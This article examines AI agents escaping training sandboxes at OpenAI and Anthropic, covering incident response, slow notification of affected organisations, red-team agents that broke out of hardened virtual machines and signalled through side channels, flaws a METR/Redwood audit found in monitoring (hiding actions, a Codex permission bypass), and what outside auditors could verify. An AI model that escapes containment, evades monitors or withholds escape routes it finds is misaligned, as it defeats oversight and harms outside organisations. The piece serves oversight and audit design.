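Stopping the run ends the leak but doesn't show how far it went. Staff should also cut the outer connection in case the agent left something running elsewhere, and copy the memory and logs before anyone resets a machine. They should then replace every key the agent could have read. Finally, they should find out whether there were earlier leaks, which takes longer than the other steps.

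Mediafax reports that OpenAI's later review found other agents that had reached outside services through the same part of the network. When a laboratory first notices an escape, earlier ones have fairly often gone unnoticed.

Companies also need to tell the outside organisations affected, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to do so. Anthropic told them within four days of starting its review, but about three months after the earliest incident it then knew of. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that an agent had got into an Australian government health portal on 18 June, and another 30 to tell the government. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Not all of these were failures of isolation, since some agents had internet access for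 their work. An organisation can't change its passwords in response to a break-in it doesn't know about, so a 30-day delay between discovery and notice is hard to defend.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, not just the run in question. Instead of resuming training of the model that had got out, the company planned a new run with further alignment work. It also added two layers of blocks, limited permitted requests to a short list, and revised its intervention procedures. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

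In the Bloomberg report that The Straits Times reprinted, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, said the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply "a Band-Aid" and carry on. Eleven days is enough time to close a gap in a filter and look for similar ones, but not much time to change how an organisation responds to alarms.

### The red-teaming before the restart

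OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents, running on its most capable cyber models, try to escape the environment used for its training runs. OpenAI groups their findings under three headings.

They escaped from virtual machines that OpenAI had already hardened and signalled to each other through side channels. Business Standard reported that they also got limited internet access through the services OpenAI had left connected. OpenAI says it has fixed flaws in several virtual machine products and told the vendors. According to Campbell, OpenAI also says it has added monitoring checks for models that try to collaborate.

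One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Indian Express reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. A laboratory with the latest release on every machine would have passed a configuration audit and still had the flaw.

According to the statement that ETV Bharat quotes, the agents found no internet route that was both easy to use and hidden from the monitors. Easy routes that the monitors can see may still exist, and those are harmless only if somebody acts on the alarm. The agent of 20 September used a visible route for well over two hours. So the result is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI has repaired its emergency stop, which the red-teaming of the barrier doesn't test.

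OpenAI has also made this red-teaming part of its safety cases, which is an improvement on trusting the sandbox until it fails. However, the result shows only that today's best models, with a given budget, didn't find a certain kind of route. The training run that the safety case permits may produce a model more capable than any on the red team. A laboratory can partly address this by repeating the exercise during the run with saved copies of the new model as attackers, although a model disposed to escape may not report a route it finds.

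A method biologists use to count fish can also estimate how many flaws a red team has missed. Suppose two teams search separately, one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. The estimate depends on the teams searching independently, and two copies of one model tend to find the same things. If 14 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would fall to about 21, the number the teams had already found, and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that none remained. The second team should be people or use a different model, ideally from another company.

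On 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk, it was still training its frontier models without live internet access. The rule was still in force, but that doesn't establish whether the barrier has held since 1 October.

### What an outside auditor could verify

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's barrier comes from OpenAI. The closest thing to an outside check is a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which examined the monitoring system but not the isolation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

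Two people found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another was a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. That such a small team found these vulnerabilities suggests that a company's own staff shouldn't be the only people looking for them.

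The terms limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the removals on their own. The review covered the system only as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

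Evaluators who work inside a company could carry trade secrets to a rival, which is a reason for such terms to keep details confidential. But it doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't retest the fixes, since retesting would reveal nothing they hadn't already seen.

With better terms, an auditor could check a good deal.

| Claim | What an auditor could do | What still rests on the developer's word |
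|---|---|---|
| Nothing gets out | Send test messages from inside to the auditor's own server | That these are all the machines that run the model |
| The settings are right | Read them from running machines, on unannounced visits | That they stay the same between visits |
| The emergency stop works | Trigger it without warning the staff on duty | That staff would respond as well in a real incident |
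| Known flaws are fixed | Repeat the attack that worked before | That the developer has disclosed every known flaw |
| Incidents are rare | Search the transcripts independently | That no transcripts are missing |

Anthropic's plans for its July incidents come closer to the last row. It said it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts and some access to the models involved. METR would still see only the transcripts Anthropic knows about, and Anthropic's first search missed a set.

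Random inspections can help catch honest mistakes. If one of a developer's 50 clusters has a bad connection, an auditor who inspects five at random has a 10% chance of visiting it, and one who inspects 25 has a 50% chance. But these visits can't find a cluster that is missing from the developer's list. To check for missing clusters, the auditor can compare the list with electricity bills and chip purchases, which are harder to leave out. The auditor can also have the developer deposit a fingerprint of each day's logs as they are written, which would reveal later changes but not logs that were never kept.
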